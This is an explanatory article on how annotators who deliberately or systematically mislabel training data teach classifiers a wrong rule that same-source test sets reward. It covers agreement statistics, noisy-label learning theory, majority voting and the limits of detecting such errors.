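# How deliberate mislabelling by annotators teaches a model a wrong pattern that evaluation misses

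## How labels are made and what counts as deliberate mislabelling

Many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples. To build a filter for abusive posts, a developer collects posts, people mark each one as abusive or harmless, and a training program adjusts the model until its answers match their labels. These people are called annotators, and developers now also use AI systems as annotators. Language models depend on similar work by raters, who compare two answers from a model and record which is better. Developers use these preference labels to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores for new answers guide the language model's training.

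Annotators make mistakes, often because they are tired or rushed. Mislabelling is deliberate when an annotator knows which label the evidence or the instructions call for and records a different one, perhaps because they believe the label ought to be different, or because they want the system to fail or favour someone. If annotators do this consistently, the model can learn the error as a rule. The usual test may then count the resulting errors as correct, because the same people labelled the test items.

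An item's recorded label is the one the dataset stores. Its true label is the one that is correct given the facts or the agreed definition of the task. A biopsy may establish the true label of a tumour scan, but only a definition can settle whether a post counts as hateful.

### From the guideline to the test set

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. They divide annotation into task design, the management of annotators while they label, quality assessment, and a last stage in which the team improves the labels or settles on final ones.

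The people who design a labelling task write a guideline that lists the categories and explains how to choose between them. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend testing the guideline in a pilot study, then handing out items in batches and checking quality after each batch. Ideally at least two annotators label every item.

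That overlap lets the project manager measure agreement. Raw percentages mislead, since two people who guess will sometimes coincide, so many projects report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

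Suppose that two annotators check 100 comments for abuse. Twenty are abusive, twenty are harmless but written in a dialect that both annotators regard as abusive in itself, and sixty are harmless and in standard English. Both annotators mark all the comments in the first two groups as abusive. Then p_o is 1, p_e is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is 1, the highest possible value, even though twenty labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues warn that high agreement does not guarantee good labels. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this but pursued high agreement anyway, because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it.

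Gold questions check annotators against known answers, usually from an expert, rather than against each other. The manager mixes these questions into the ordinary work, and annotators who fail too many get retraining or leave the project. In the dialect example, this works only if some of the gold questions are harmless comments in dialect. If they are all plain insults and plain pleasantries, both annotators pass. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees made the general point that unrepresentative gold labels will systematically miss problems. Some projects use no experts and instead score each annotator by distance from the majority. If the other annotators misread the dialect, the one who reads it correctly gets the lowest score.

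When annotators disagree, the project has to choose a single label. A skilled annotator can adjudicate by inspecting the item and deciding, or the project can take a majority vote. Klie and colleagues explain that voting assumes all annotators are equally reliable and make errors uniformly at random. Voting works well when one annotator slips, but when two out of three share a mistaken belief, it keeps their label and drops the third annotator's correct one from the final dataset.

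Many projects do not report whether they take these precautions, so it is hard to know how often they do. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those that used manual annotation, 9% mentioned control questions and 18% gave an estimated error rate. Where items had several labels that needed adjudication, 46% did not explain how they chose the final label. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting had improved, but papers still often left out the annotators' training, the adjudication and the agreement values. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators do not usually record which rule they relied on for a given item. Someone who later finds a strange label therefore cannot tell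 whether the annotator misread a rule, never knew of it, or overrode it.

The developer splits the dataset only after every label is final. One part becomes the training set, a smaller part becomes the validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and the rest becomes the test set. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) describes this held-out test set as the typical basis for judging a machine-learning application. Because the split comes after labelling, any habit that the annotators brought to the training items is also present in the test items, which makes this a same-source test set.

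Measured accuracy is the share of test items on which the model matches the recorded label. It can then differ from true accuracy, the share on which the model matches the true label. On a test set with the same mix as the 100 comments, a model that flags abuse and also flags all dialect would have a measured accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 80%. A model that made no mistakes would have a measured accuracy of 80%, and the developer would probably discard it.

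### Whose view the guideline asks for

Whether a label is wrong depends on the question the annotator was asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. A descriptive guideline invites annotators to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A prescriptive guideline sets out one view for every annotator to apply, whatever they think themselves. Social media companies need prescriptive data because they have content policies to enforce. In 2021, a whistleblower shared one such policy, Facebook's 300-page guidelines for its moderators.

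To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20 (a version of kappa that handles more than two annotators). The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. The third, a control group, answered the same prescriptive question with only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, and their disagreements looked much like the first group's.

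The control group matters most for judging annotators' conduct. Its members were asked a prescriptive question but still seem to have answered from their own views, and there is no sign that any of them did so in defiance of the instructions. A thin guideline gives annotators little else to go on. Röttger and colleagues think that most language datasets were made without choosing between the two kinds of guideline. In such a dataset, it may be impossible to tell whether a given label broke a rule.

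Under a descriptive guideline, an annotator who reports their sincere opinion has given the correct label, however unpleasant the opinion. They can deliberately mislabel only by misreporting that opinion.

### Deliberate mislabelling and what resembles it

Deliberate mislabelling is knowingly recording a label that departs from the evidence or the instructions. It takes two main forms. In belief-driven mislabelling, annotators believe their label is right, whatever the instructions require. In malicious mislabelling, they know the label is wrong and want its effect, such as a spam filter that lets their own messages through. Several other kinds of behaviour can produce the same labels, but they are not deliberate mislabelling because the annotator does not knowingly depart from the evidence or the instructions when labelling.

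Slips are the easiest wrong labels to exclude from deliberate mislabelling. *Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023) describes how pairs of expert annotators compared their labels for a dataset of tweets about Jews and Israel. Some disagreements came from fatigue, missing context or overlooking part of a message. The annotators resolved nearly all of their disagreements by discussing them.

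Careless work done for speed comes closer to deliberate mislabelling. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described annotators who judged the sentiment of a text by scanning for keywords. Such annotators may well know that their work is poor, but they do not know which labels are wrong and have not chosen a false label for any item. They are indifferent to whether a label is true, whereas a deliberate mislabeller has a view of what the label should be and chooses a different one.

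Annotators who honestly disagree are not at fault if the question has no fixed answer or the guideline leaves it open, and neither are annotators who follow a faulty guideline. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, imagine a research team whose only instruction is to produce "a good output from a chatbot", so its annotators have to guess what the team wants. One of them might paste in text from ChatGPT in good faith, believing that good chatbot output is exactly what a chatbot produces. Another annotator might do the same in a project that expressly forbade it. The data would look alike, but only better task design would help in the first case, and only a change in the annotator's conduct in the second. A participant in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) also described requirements that pass through several parties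 and reach the annotators incomplete or altered.

Existing classifications of label problems mostly leave out intent. Harvey and colleagues list five sources: error, ambiguous instructions, impossibility (the item does not contain the answer), subjectivity, and an annotator from the wrong population. They define error as the annotator not following the instructions, so the category includes both sabotage and mistakes made because the annotator was tired.

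### Three hard cases

An annotator might mark posts in African American English as abusive even though the instructions state that dialect alone is no ground for doing so. This is belief-driven mislabelling if the annotator understood the instruction but overrode it because they believed such speech is abusive. In a descriptive task, which asks for the annotator's own opinion, the same label would be accurate. Annotators can also produce the same labels without deciding to override the instructions. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, which Beck summarises, annotators marked fewer statements as toxic after instructions to consider the writer's dialect and ethnicity. Röttger and colleagues note that such prompts reduced racial bias without eliminating it. Some of the remaining bias may have been defiance and some a habit of reading that annotators did not notice in themselves, but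 the labels alone do not show how much was each.

Annotators who disagree with a guideline can still follow it if they have a separate way to record their disagreement. In a study by Jikeli and colleagues, eight annotators applied the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism to 6,941 tweets and had to name the section of the definition that made a tweet antisemitic. If they felt that a tweet was antisemitic but found no section that fitted, they were to label it as not antisemitic and tick a box to record disagreement with the definition. They could also tick the box when a tweet met the definition but they felt it was not antisemitic. Annotators who use the box this way have not mislabelled anything, even though they personally reject the label, because the task's true label is whatever the definition requires. An annotator who ignores the box and follows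 a sincere conviction against the definition has mislabelled deliberately.

Defining deliberate mislabelling as a deliberate departure from the instructions is awkward when the question has a factual answer. Suppose a guideline for chest X-rays contains a mistaken criterion, and one radiologist departs from it to record what the scan shows. The definition counts this as deliberate mislabelling, even though the label is true. Meanwhile, colleagues who follow the guideline introduce errors without meaning to. Differences between recorded and true labels damage a model, and departing from the instructions does not always create them.

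The hardest case is the annotator who follows a supervisor's private rule. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on observations of work at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. A reviewer in Buenos Aires said she took questions she could not resolve to her team leader, who could pass them to quality assurance, which took them to the client. The founder of the Sofia firm said of clients that "we usually obey everything that they say". The firms left the criteria behind these decisions largely undocumented. A private rule therefore reaches annotators through the same channel as a legitimate one, and those who take it for the client's wish are merely obeying a faulty instruction. If the supervisor knows the rule is wrong, the supervisor is deliberately mislabelling through them. An annotator who sees that the rule contradicts both the guideline and the evidence, but applies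 it to keep the job, also knowingly records a false label. The supervisor's motive explains the pattern of errors, while this annotator neither believes the label nor wants its effect, so the two forms do not quite cover the case.

### Pattern, motive and the difficulty of proving intent

A label error is random if the chance of it occurring does not depend on the item's content. A systematic label error recurs on items that share some feature, so the feature predicts the error. In the 100 comments, a model could learn a rule from twenty wrong labels if they were all on dialect comments, but not if they were scattered at random over the whole set.

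Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break labelling error down further. For annotator i, item j and occasion t they write

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where β_j stands for the difficulty of the item, ρ_i for the annotator's stable tendencies and σ_ijt for passing influences such as tiredness. For tasks on which people may hold different views of the truth they add a term δ_ij, the lasting difference between how this annotator and the wider population read the item. Slips belong in σ. A conviction about dialect would sit mainly in δ, since it attaches to some items and not to others.

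They tested the scheme on 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, although the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations. Differences between annotators and between occasions remained after accounting for ambiguity. In this part of the analysis, an error meant a departure from the consensus, so a mistaken belief shared by all four annotators would have counted as correct.

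During training, a program compares the model's output with the recorded label and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The program has no access to the reasons behind the label, so the model learns the same pattern from the same labelled items whether the labels came from spite, conviction or a misprinted guideline.

Motive still matters because it affects which items are mislabelled. Errors that come from a conviction cluster around its subject, such as a dialect, a group or a type of claim. Clustering doesn't prove conviction, though, because annotators who scan for keywords produce it too. Motive also affects how annotators respond to checks such as gold questions. Someone who sincerely thinks a dialect is abusive has little reason to treat gold questions differently from other items, unless their job is at stake, while a saboteur has a strong reason to spot them and answer correctly.

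The remedy depends on why the annotator mislabelled. Retraining helps people who misunderstood the task. It will do less for those who understood it but disagree, and giving them a way to register dissent may work better. If the annotator is a saboteur, the manager can only remove them and have the items labelled again. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers misjudged the cause. They treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of people, when the task was more likely ambiguous or impossible.

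Inferring motive from the data is much harder. *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors* (Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan, 2025) covers information that people enter in records such as loan or job applications. It offers a research plan without results, but most of the obstacles it describes apply to annotators as well. Real datasets don't record which errors were intentional, so nobody can train a detector on known cases. Neither the size of an error nor its effect on the model is enough to show intent. In a set of census records used to predict income, Abdelmaksoud and colleagues swapped two digits in one person's capital gains, from 2,635 to 6,235. The change looks like a typing slip, but it flipped the model's prediction. They then edited a record so that a high-school graduate from Mexico became a person from the United States with a doctorate. That looks like fraud, but the prediction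 did not change.

Deliberate mislabelling is even harder to identify in groups, because people from the same region or background may make the same errors without coordinating. Ten annotators who all mark a dialect as abusive may have agreed to do so, or may just share a culture. A manipulator who knows what ordinary errors look like can also imitate them. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues therefore propose replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a score between 0 and 1, based on clues such as incentive, rarity and effect. They plan to test it on errors they insert themselves, so it would remain unclear how well the score works against real manipulators.

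Asking annotators about their labels a second time provides some of the missing evidence. In the dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed, four annotators wrote an explanation for each label, then judged the pooled labels and explanations two months later under blinded conditions. A label that its annotator rejects on a second look was probably a slip, while one the annotator upholds was more likely a considered view. A malicious annotator could also uphold a false label, however. Few projects collect this evidence. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, report whether the same annotator gives the same answer twice.

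## What theory predicts about training and testing on wrong labels

Training uses only the recorded labels, not the reasons behind them. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can therefore predict which wrong labels a model will generalize from, which it will ignore, and what score it will get in each case.

Most of the calculations below use one invented example. A developer wants a model that tells cars from vans and has 10,000 images, half of cars and half of vans. Of the cars, 500 are red. Most of the annotators believe that red cars ought to count as vans, and they label 400 of the 500 "van", although the guideline doesn't support this. Every other label is correct, so 4% of the recorded labels are wrong, all of them on red cars.

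### What the training program minimises

For each image, a typical classifier computes a score z for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The program then compares these probabilities with the recorded label, usually by means of a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σ_c y_c log p_c

Here y_c is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Teaching materials tend to describe y as the truth. In *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the 1 marks the "true class", and lecture slides from the University of Illinois equate the reference label with the true probability of the class. This description is harmless when the labels are correct, but the formula uses the label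 that an annotator recorded, whether or not it is correct.

The derivative of the loss shows which way training pushes the model. Since the y_c add up to 1, the loss equals −Σ_c y_c z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k), and differentiating with respect to one score gives

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the recorded label, and the true label doesn't appear in it. Suppose the model gives a red car a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "van", and the annotator recorded "van". The gradient is 0.9 for the car score and −0.9 for the van score. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it lowers the car score and raises the van score. A wrong label has a larger effect when the model is more confident in the right answer. If the model had given "car" a probability of only 0.6, the gradient for the car score would have been 0.6.

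Other images push back. Suppose the model can recognise red cars as a group but finds nothing that distinguishes the 400 mislabelled ones from the other 100, so it gives them all the same probability p of being a van. Each of the 400 raises the van score with a force of 1 − p, and each of the 100 lowers it with a force of p. The two sides balance when

400(1 − p) = 100p

which gives p = 0.8, exactly the share of red cars recorded as vans. The same holds in general: the model that minimises the expected cross-entropy gives every input the probability of its recorded label. A classifier normally outputs the most probable class, so this one will call every red car a van, even those like the 100 that the annotators labelled correctly.

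*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) distinguishes the expected loss on true labels from the expected loss on recorded labels. Training on faulty data minimises the loss on recorded labels. The paper defines training as noise-tolerant if the resulting model predicts the true label as often as a model that minimises the loss on true labels. This depends partly on the loss function and partly on how the errors are distributed.

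### When the true label survives

A short formula covers most of the cases. Let t be the probability that an image's true label is "van", a the chance that annotators record a true van as a car, and b the chance that they record a true car as a van. As Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show, the probability r that the recorded label is "van" is

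r = (1 − a)t + b(1 − t)

The first term covers vans that keep their label and the second covers cars that lose theirs. All the quantities may differ from image to image.

If annotators flip both classes at the same rate e, the formula rearranges to

r − ½ = (1 − 2e)(t − ½)

When e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so r and t are on the same side of one half and the most probable class does not change. Random errors at a rate of 4% raise the probability that a clear image of a car is labelled "van" from 0 to 0.04. At a rate of 45%, "car" is still the more probable label, at 0.55 against 0.45. The result also holds if the rate varies between images, for example with more errors on blurred images than on sharp ones, provided that for each image the rate is below one half and the same for both classes.

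More errors do mean that the developer needs more data. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a learner who has a list of N possible rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. A recent survey, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, puts the sufficient number of examples at

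m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

where ε is the true error rate that the learner must stay below, δ is the acceptable chance of failing to do so, and η is an upper limit on the rate of random flips, itself below one half. Raising η from 4% to 45% multiplies this number by about 85. At exactly one half the labels are coin tosses and no number of examples would help. Above one half, Angluin and Laird observe, the labels are informative again, but they describe the opposite rule equally well, with a smaller error rate.

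Angluin and Laird considered a single error rate for the whole dataset. In the red car example, the rate passes one half in only part of the dataset. For a red car, t is 0 and b is 0.8, so r is 0.8 and the model learns the reverse of the truth for red cars. This happens even though only 4% of all labels are wrong, because the result depends on the error rate within a group that the model can recognise.

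A systematic error therefore does not always produce a wrong rule. If the annotators had mislabelled 200 of the 500 red cars, the model would still classify red cars as cars, though with a probability of only 0.6. A toll system that treated any vehicle with at least a 30% chance of being a van as a van would still get them wrong. Once more than 250 were mislabelled, the model would classify red cars as vans. Diochnos constructs an example in which an adversary flips just over half the labels in selected groups, and a learner that minimises disagreements learns the opposite rule for each group. The survey also notes that error rates above one half can arise when an earlier model supplies the labels, because that model may be consistently wrong about part of the data. If the developer used the red-car model to annotate a second dataset, the error rate on red cars would rise from 80% to 100%.

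Errors that depend on the class but not on the individual image have a milder effect. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that they move the cut-off. The model trained on recorded labels ends up choosing "van" whenever

t > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b)

With equal rates this cut-off is one half, as before. If annotators record 40% of all cars as vans and never make the opposite mistake, it falls to one sixth. The model still classifies clear images correctly, but it now labels a blurred vehicle with a 30% chance of being a van as a van. Natarajan and colleagues correct for this by giving mistakes on the two classes different weights in the loss. On an artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. The correction assumes that the flip rate is the same for every image in a class, which is not true when annotators mislabel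 according to a belief about red cars.

Researchers often add a condition to make the general problem manageable. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) assumes that a + b is below 1 for every item, so the recorded labels always carry some signal. The red cars satisfy this condition. If some of the vans are red too and the annotators label those correctly, then among red vehicles a is 0 and b is 0.8. Red vans get a van probability of 1 and red cars get 0.8, so a cut-off at 0.9 would separate them perfectly. But the usual cut-off of one half classifies both groups as vans, and the developer cannot tell from the recorded labels that it should be moved.

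With more than two classes, the tipping point depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. Suppose a share e of the labels in a group is wrong, spread evenly over s wrong classes. The true label remains the most common as long as 1 − e > e/s, or e < s/(s + 1). This threshold is 90% when the errors are spread over nine wrong classes, but only 50% when they all fall in one. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) also concludes that the tipping point depends on the spread of the errors and not on the total number of classes. The paper finds that accuracy on true labels follows an S-shaped curve as errors increase, so it can change little at first and then fall sharply. Annotators who share a belief usually favour one particular wrong label, which is about the worst case for a given number of errors.

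### Why the test rewards the wrong model

Suppose the same annotators label a test set with the same mix of images and mislabel it in the same way. A model that calls every red car a van disagrees with the recorded label only on the red cars that the annotators got right, which are 1% of the images. Its measured accuracy is 99%, but its true accuracy is 95% because it is wrong about every red car. A model that classifies every vehicle correctly disagrees with all the wrong labels, so its measured accuracy is 96%.

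If the same number of wrong labels, 400 in every 10,000, fall at random across the training and test images, the model learns to tell cars from vans with 100% true accuracy. Its measured accuracy is 96%, because it cannot predict which test labels are wrong.

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy, errors on red cars | Measured accuracy, errors at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifies every vehicle correctly | 100% | 96% | 96% |
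| Calls every red car a van | 95% | 99% | 91.4% |

The figure of 91.4% comes from a relation that Angluin and Laird derived and Diochnos restates. If η is the rate of random flips, a model's rate of disagreement with the recorded labels is

η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate

For the red-car model, the expected disagreement is 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.086. If η is below one half, a model with a higher true error also has a higher expected disagreement. Random errors lower the scores of good models and narrow the gaps between them, but they don't change the ranking if the test set is large enough.

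Label errors concentrated on one group can make a worse model score higher than a better one. If the group makes up a share g of the test set and a share w of its labels is wrong, a model that is wrong about the whole group outscores a perfect model by g(2w − 1). With g = 0.05 and w = 0.8, the gap is three percentage points.

If the same annotators also labelled the validation set, a developer who picks the model with the highest score will choose the faulty model over the correct one, and a larger validation set will only make that mistake more certain. The same can happen within a single training run. Networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so an early version might still classify red cars correctly, but the validation set would count those answers as errors, and the developer would keep training.

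The developer may also conclude that the labels are better than they are. When flips are random and the candidate rules include the correct one, the best rule's disagreement rate equals the rate of wrong labels, so with enough data the developer can use the first to estimate the second. In the red car example, this method gives an error rate of 1% when the real one is 4%, and the labels treated as errors are the 100 correct labels on red cars. A developer who compared the two datasets would probably think the one with the harmful errors was cleaner.

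A correctly labelled test set removes the reversal, but it may not expose the fault. The red-car model would score 95% on it, which many developers would accept if they had no better model to compare it with. If only 10 in every 10,000 images showed red cars, the model would score 99.9%. A test set of 1,000 images would then contain one red car on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Reporting accuracy separately by colour would reveal the problem if the test set had enough red cars, but the developer would first have to suspect that colour mattered.

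### What the calculation assumes

These results describe an ideal learner that has plenty of examples of each group, can represent any rule the labels imply, finds the rule that minimises the loss, and can recognise the group in the data. When one of these conditions fails, the outcome can be better or worse than in the example.

If the developer converts the images to greyscale, the model can't distinguish red cars from other cars (assuming that they have the same shapes). Only 400 of the 5,000 cars (8%) are wrongly labelled "van", so the model classifies all the cars correctly, with a true accuracy of 100% and a measured accuracy of 96%. A model could also classify red cars correctly if it had too little capacity to learn an exception for them, or only a handful of them to learn from, because it would still apply the rule for ordinary cars.

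A model with high capacity has the opposite problem, since it may memorise individual labels. Suppose a model copies the label of the most similar training image, and 4% of both training and test labels are wrong at random. It then misclassifies 4% of new images and has a measured accuracy of about 92%, so random errors are no longer harmless. Some training methods are also vulnerable to random label errors. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that this is true of a family of boosting algorithms, which combine many weak classifiers into a strong one.

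The calculation also assumes that the mix of images will be the same in use as in the test. If the developer sells the model to a city where 30% of vehicles are red cars, the model's true accuracy there will be 70%, but its accuracy on the original test set will still be 99%.

### Errors that someone chooses

So far only the number of wrong labels and their position have mattered. A saboteur could choose both with the aim of doing as much damage as possible. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed a very strong adversary, who knows the correct rule, can see the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. Each example has a fixed chance β of falling into the adversary's hands, and the adversary may replace it with any image and any label. Kearns and Li proved that no learning method can guarantee a true error rate below ε, for every possible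 mix of data, unless

β < ε / (1 + ε)

They explain that 90% accuracy requires keeping such errors below about 10%. This limit applies no matter how much data or computing time the learner has.

Diochnos gives a simplified version of the proof, applied here to the vehicle example. Two rules agree on everything except red cars, which make up 5% of the images. One rule calls them cars and the other calls them vans. Whichever rule is correct, the adversary replaces each captured example with a red car carrying the wrong label. If β is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, then correctly labelled red cars also make up about 4.8% of the training data. Red cars therefore appear equally often with each label, and the data look the same under both rules. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess lowers its true accuracy by 5 percentage points.

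Annotators are weaker than this adversary in that they usually can't replace the images. But they may be stronger in that an annotator who looks at every image can choose which to mislabel, while Kearns and Li's adversary can alter only examples selected by chance. A group of annotators who target red cars can reverse the rule with 251 wrong labels, about 2.5% of the dataset and roughly half the share that Kearns and Li's adversary needs. Diochnos classes such deliberate selection as a poisoning attack and separates it from noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary can alter.

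The harm an adversary can do depends heavily on whether they can choose which examples to mislabel. Diochnos also presents a theorem by Sloan about an adversary who can change labels but not images, and only on examples picked at random at a rate below one half. Under the assumptions of Angluin and Laird's result, the number of examples that suffices for random flips also suffices against this adversary. The worst the adversary can do to the correct rule is to flip every label they are allowed to change, which amounts to random noise. Each label they leave alone gives the correct rule one more match, and no rival rule can gain more than one match from it.

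This suggests that assigning images at random helps protect against a lone saboteur. Someone who receives a random tenth of the dataset will see about 50 of the 500 red cars, too few to reverse the rule if the others label honestly. Random assignment offers no protection when most annotators share the belief, because together they still mislabel 400 of the red cars.

### Hard items and chance agreement

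Some systematic differences between annotators affect only the items that are hard to judge. *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) divides items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, which each annotator labels as if by tossing a coin. The coin may be biased, and the bias may differ between annotators. When all annotators happen to choose the same label for a hard item, it is mistaken for an easy one. The paper defines annotation noise as the proportion of hard items among those on which annotators agree, and cites a case where it was probably about 15%.

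Beigman and Beigman Klebanov examine the danger that hard items in the training set could make the model wrong about easy ones. In their worst case, the hard items lie in a band close to the boundary between the classes. Each hard item's label is a coin toss, but by chance one class will get somewhat more of them, and this surplus can shift the boundary enough to misclassify a few easy items. For a learner that minimises the number of disagreements with the training labels, the share of easy items misclassified this way shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of training items N grows. With 10,000 items and 15% annotation noise, the model could still misclassify about 1% of easy items, at the 95% confidence level.

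However, minimising the number of disagreements exactly takes too much computation on large datasets, so practical programs minimise something easier. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov also study the voted perceptron, an algorithm then common in language technology. It goes through the examples one by one, moves its boundary after each mistake, and classifies new items by a vote among all the boundaries it has held. Hard items far from the true boundary can keep moving the algorithm's boundary away from the true one. Under a simplified model of the algorithm's behaviour, the share of easy items it gets wrong does not shrink as the dataset grows.

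The reassuring results about random errors therefore do not hold for every training method, even when annotators share no belief and only guess at random on difficult items. When annotators do share a belief, their errors lean in the same direction, and more data will not cancel them out under any method. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov also describe a 2008 study by Reidsma and op den Akker, in which one annotator's biases were sometimes regular enough for a model to learn. The model then did badly on test data from a different annotator. If the test data had come from the first annotator, the bias would have raised the model's score.

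### Why more annotators can make it worse

Majority voting works very well when annotators' errors on a given image are independent of each other. Suppose five annotators each have an 80% chance of being right. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The majority is correct 94% of the time, and adding annotators brings the figure close to 100%.

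Now suppose that 60% of a large pool of annotators share a false belief about the image and label it accordingly, while the other 40% label it correctly. The project draws five people from the pool at random. The probability that at least three of them hold the belief is

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The majority is now wrong 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single annotator. Adding annotators raises the error rate because the vote reflects the pool more accurately, and most of the pool is wrong.

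| Annotators per image | Majority right, if each is independently right 80% of the time | Majority wrong, if 60% of the pool shares a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Both situations can occur in one project. Annotators who label 95% of all images correctly may still mislabel most red cars, and their average accuracy does not show this.

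The 400 wrong labels in the red-car dataset could have come from a pool of annotators in which 80% hold the belief and one person labels each image. If the developer tries to improve the labels by collecting five for each image and taking the majority, about 471 of the 500 red cars will be labelled as vans, up from 400. On a test set labelled in the same way, the faulty model's measured accuracy rises from 99% to 99.7%, and the perfect model's falls from 96% to 95.3%.

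Agreement statistics are misleading in the same way. Two annotators drawn from this pool will agree on every image that doesn't show a red car and on 68% of those that do (0.8² + 0.2²), so their overall agreement is 98.4%. If instead each annotator made independent mistakes on 4% of all images, they would agree on only 92.3%. A manager who judged the two projects by agreement would prefer the one that teaches the model a false rule. More elaborate ways of combining labels have the same weakness if they give extra weight to annotators who agree with the others.

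### Two worlds, one dataset

No analysis of the recorded labels alone can reliably find the error, because two different cases could produce the same 10,000 images with the same labels. In the first, the 500 red vehicles are ordinary cars, and the annotators have mislabelled 400 of them as vans. In the second, the client is a delivery company whose small red vehicles look like cars but count as vans under the guideline. There the annotators labelled 400 correctly and mislabelled the other 100 by accident. A model that calls all 500 vans and gets every other image right has a true accuracy of 95% in the first case and 100% in the second. A program that works only from the images and labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

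Statisticians say in such a case that the truth is not identifiable from the data. Im and Grigas prove a precise version. They allow the flip rates to depend on both the item and its true label, and require only that the two rates for any item add up to no more than some number ρ below 1. Their proof uses three kinds of item. The first kind is always positive and the second always negative, so the learner has fixed points to work from. The third is ambiguous. With ρ = 0.4, it is truly positive 62.5% of the time in one world and 37.5% of the time in the other. In the first world annotators turn 20% of its positive labels negative, and in the second they turn 20% of its negative labels positive. Both give recorded labels that are half positive and half negative:

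0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5

0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5

The best answer for the third kind of item differs between the worlds, but the recorded data have the same distribution. Im and Grigas conclude that for any learning method and any number of recorded labels, there is some situation in which the method's expected error exceeds the best possible by at least ρ/16, which is 2.5 percentage points for ρ = 0.4. They also show that ordinary training, with no correction for wrong labels, has an excess error of at most a constant multiple of ρ once there is enough data. In the worst case, more sophisticated methods can therefore improve on ordinary training only by a constant factor, unless they make further assumptions.

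If the flip rates depended only on the class, a developer could measure them on items with known labels and apply them everywhere else. But when annotators treat red cars differently, the developer can't infer their error rate on red cars from their error rate on blue ones.

Even when labelling errors depend only on an item's true class, the recorded data may not determine the best classifier if the developer doesn't know the error rates. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) considers this case and assumes that the developer knows how common each class really is. The recorded data then determine the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common. If vans and cars are equally common, for example, a vehicle is as likely to be a van as a car when its probability of being recorded as a van equals the average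 across all images, so the developer can use that average as the cut-off. With any other proportions, or with more classes, the right cut-off depends on the unknown rates.

Wrong labels can still be detected, but only with something from outside the recorded labels, either a justified assumption about how the errors arose or some labels from a source that does not share the belief. The assumption that most labels in every recognisable group are correct would be enough for the vehicles, but it is false in the first world, and nobody can tell that from the recorded labels. A person who looks at the images and sees cars is also using outside information, namely the guideline and knowledge of what cars look like. A small amount of outside information can be enough. If someone who knew the guideline and did not share the annotators' belief checked 100 images at random, they would find about four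 wrong labels on average, all on red cars.

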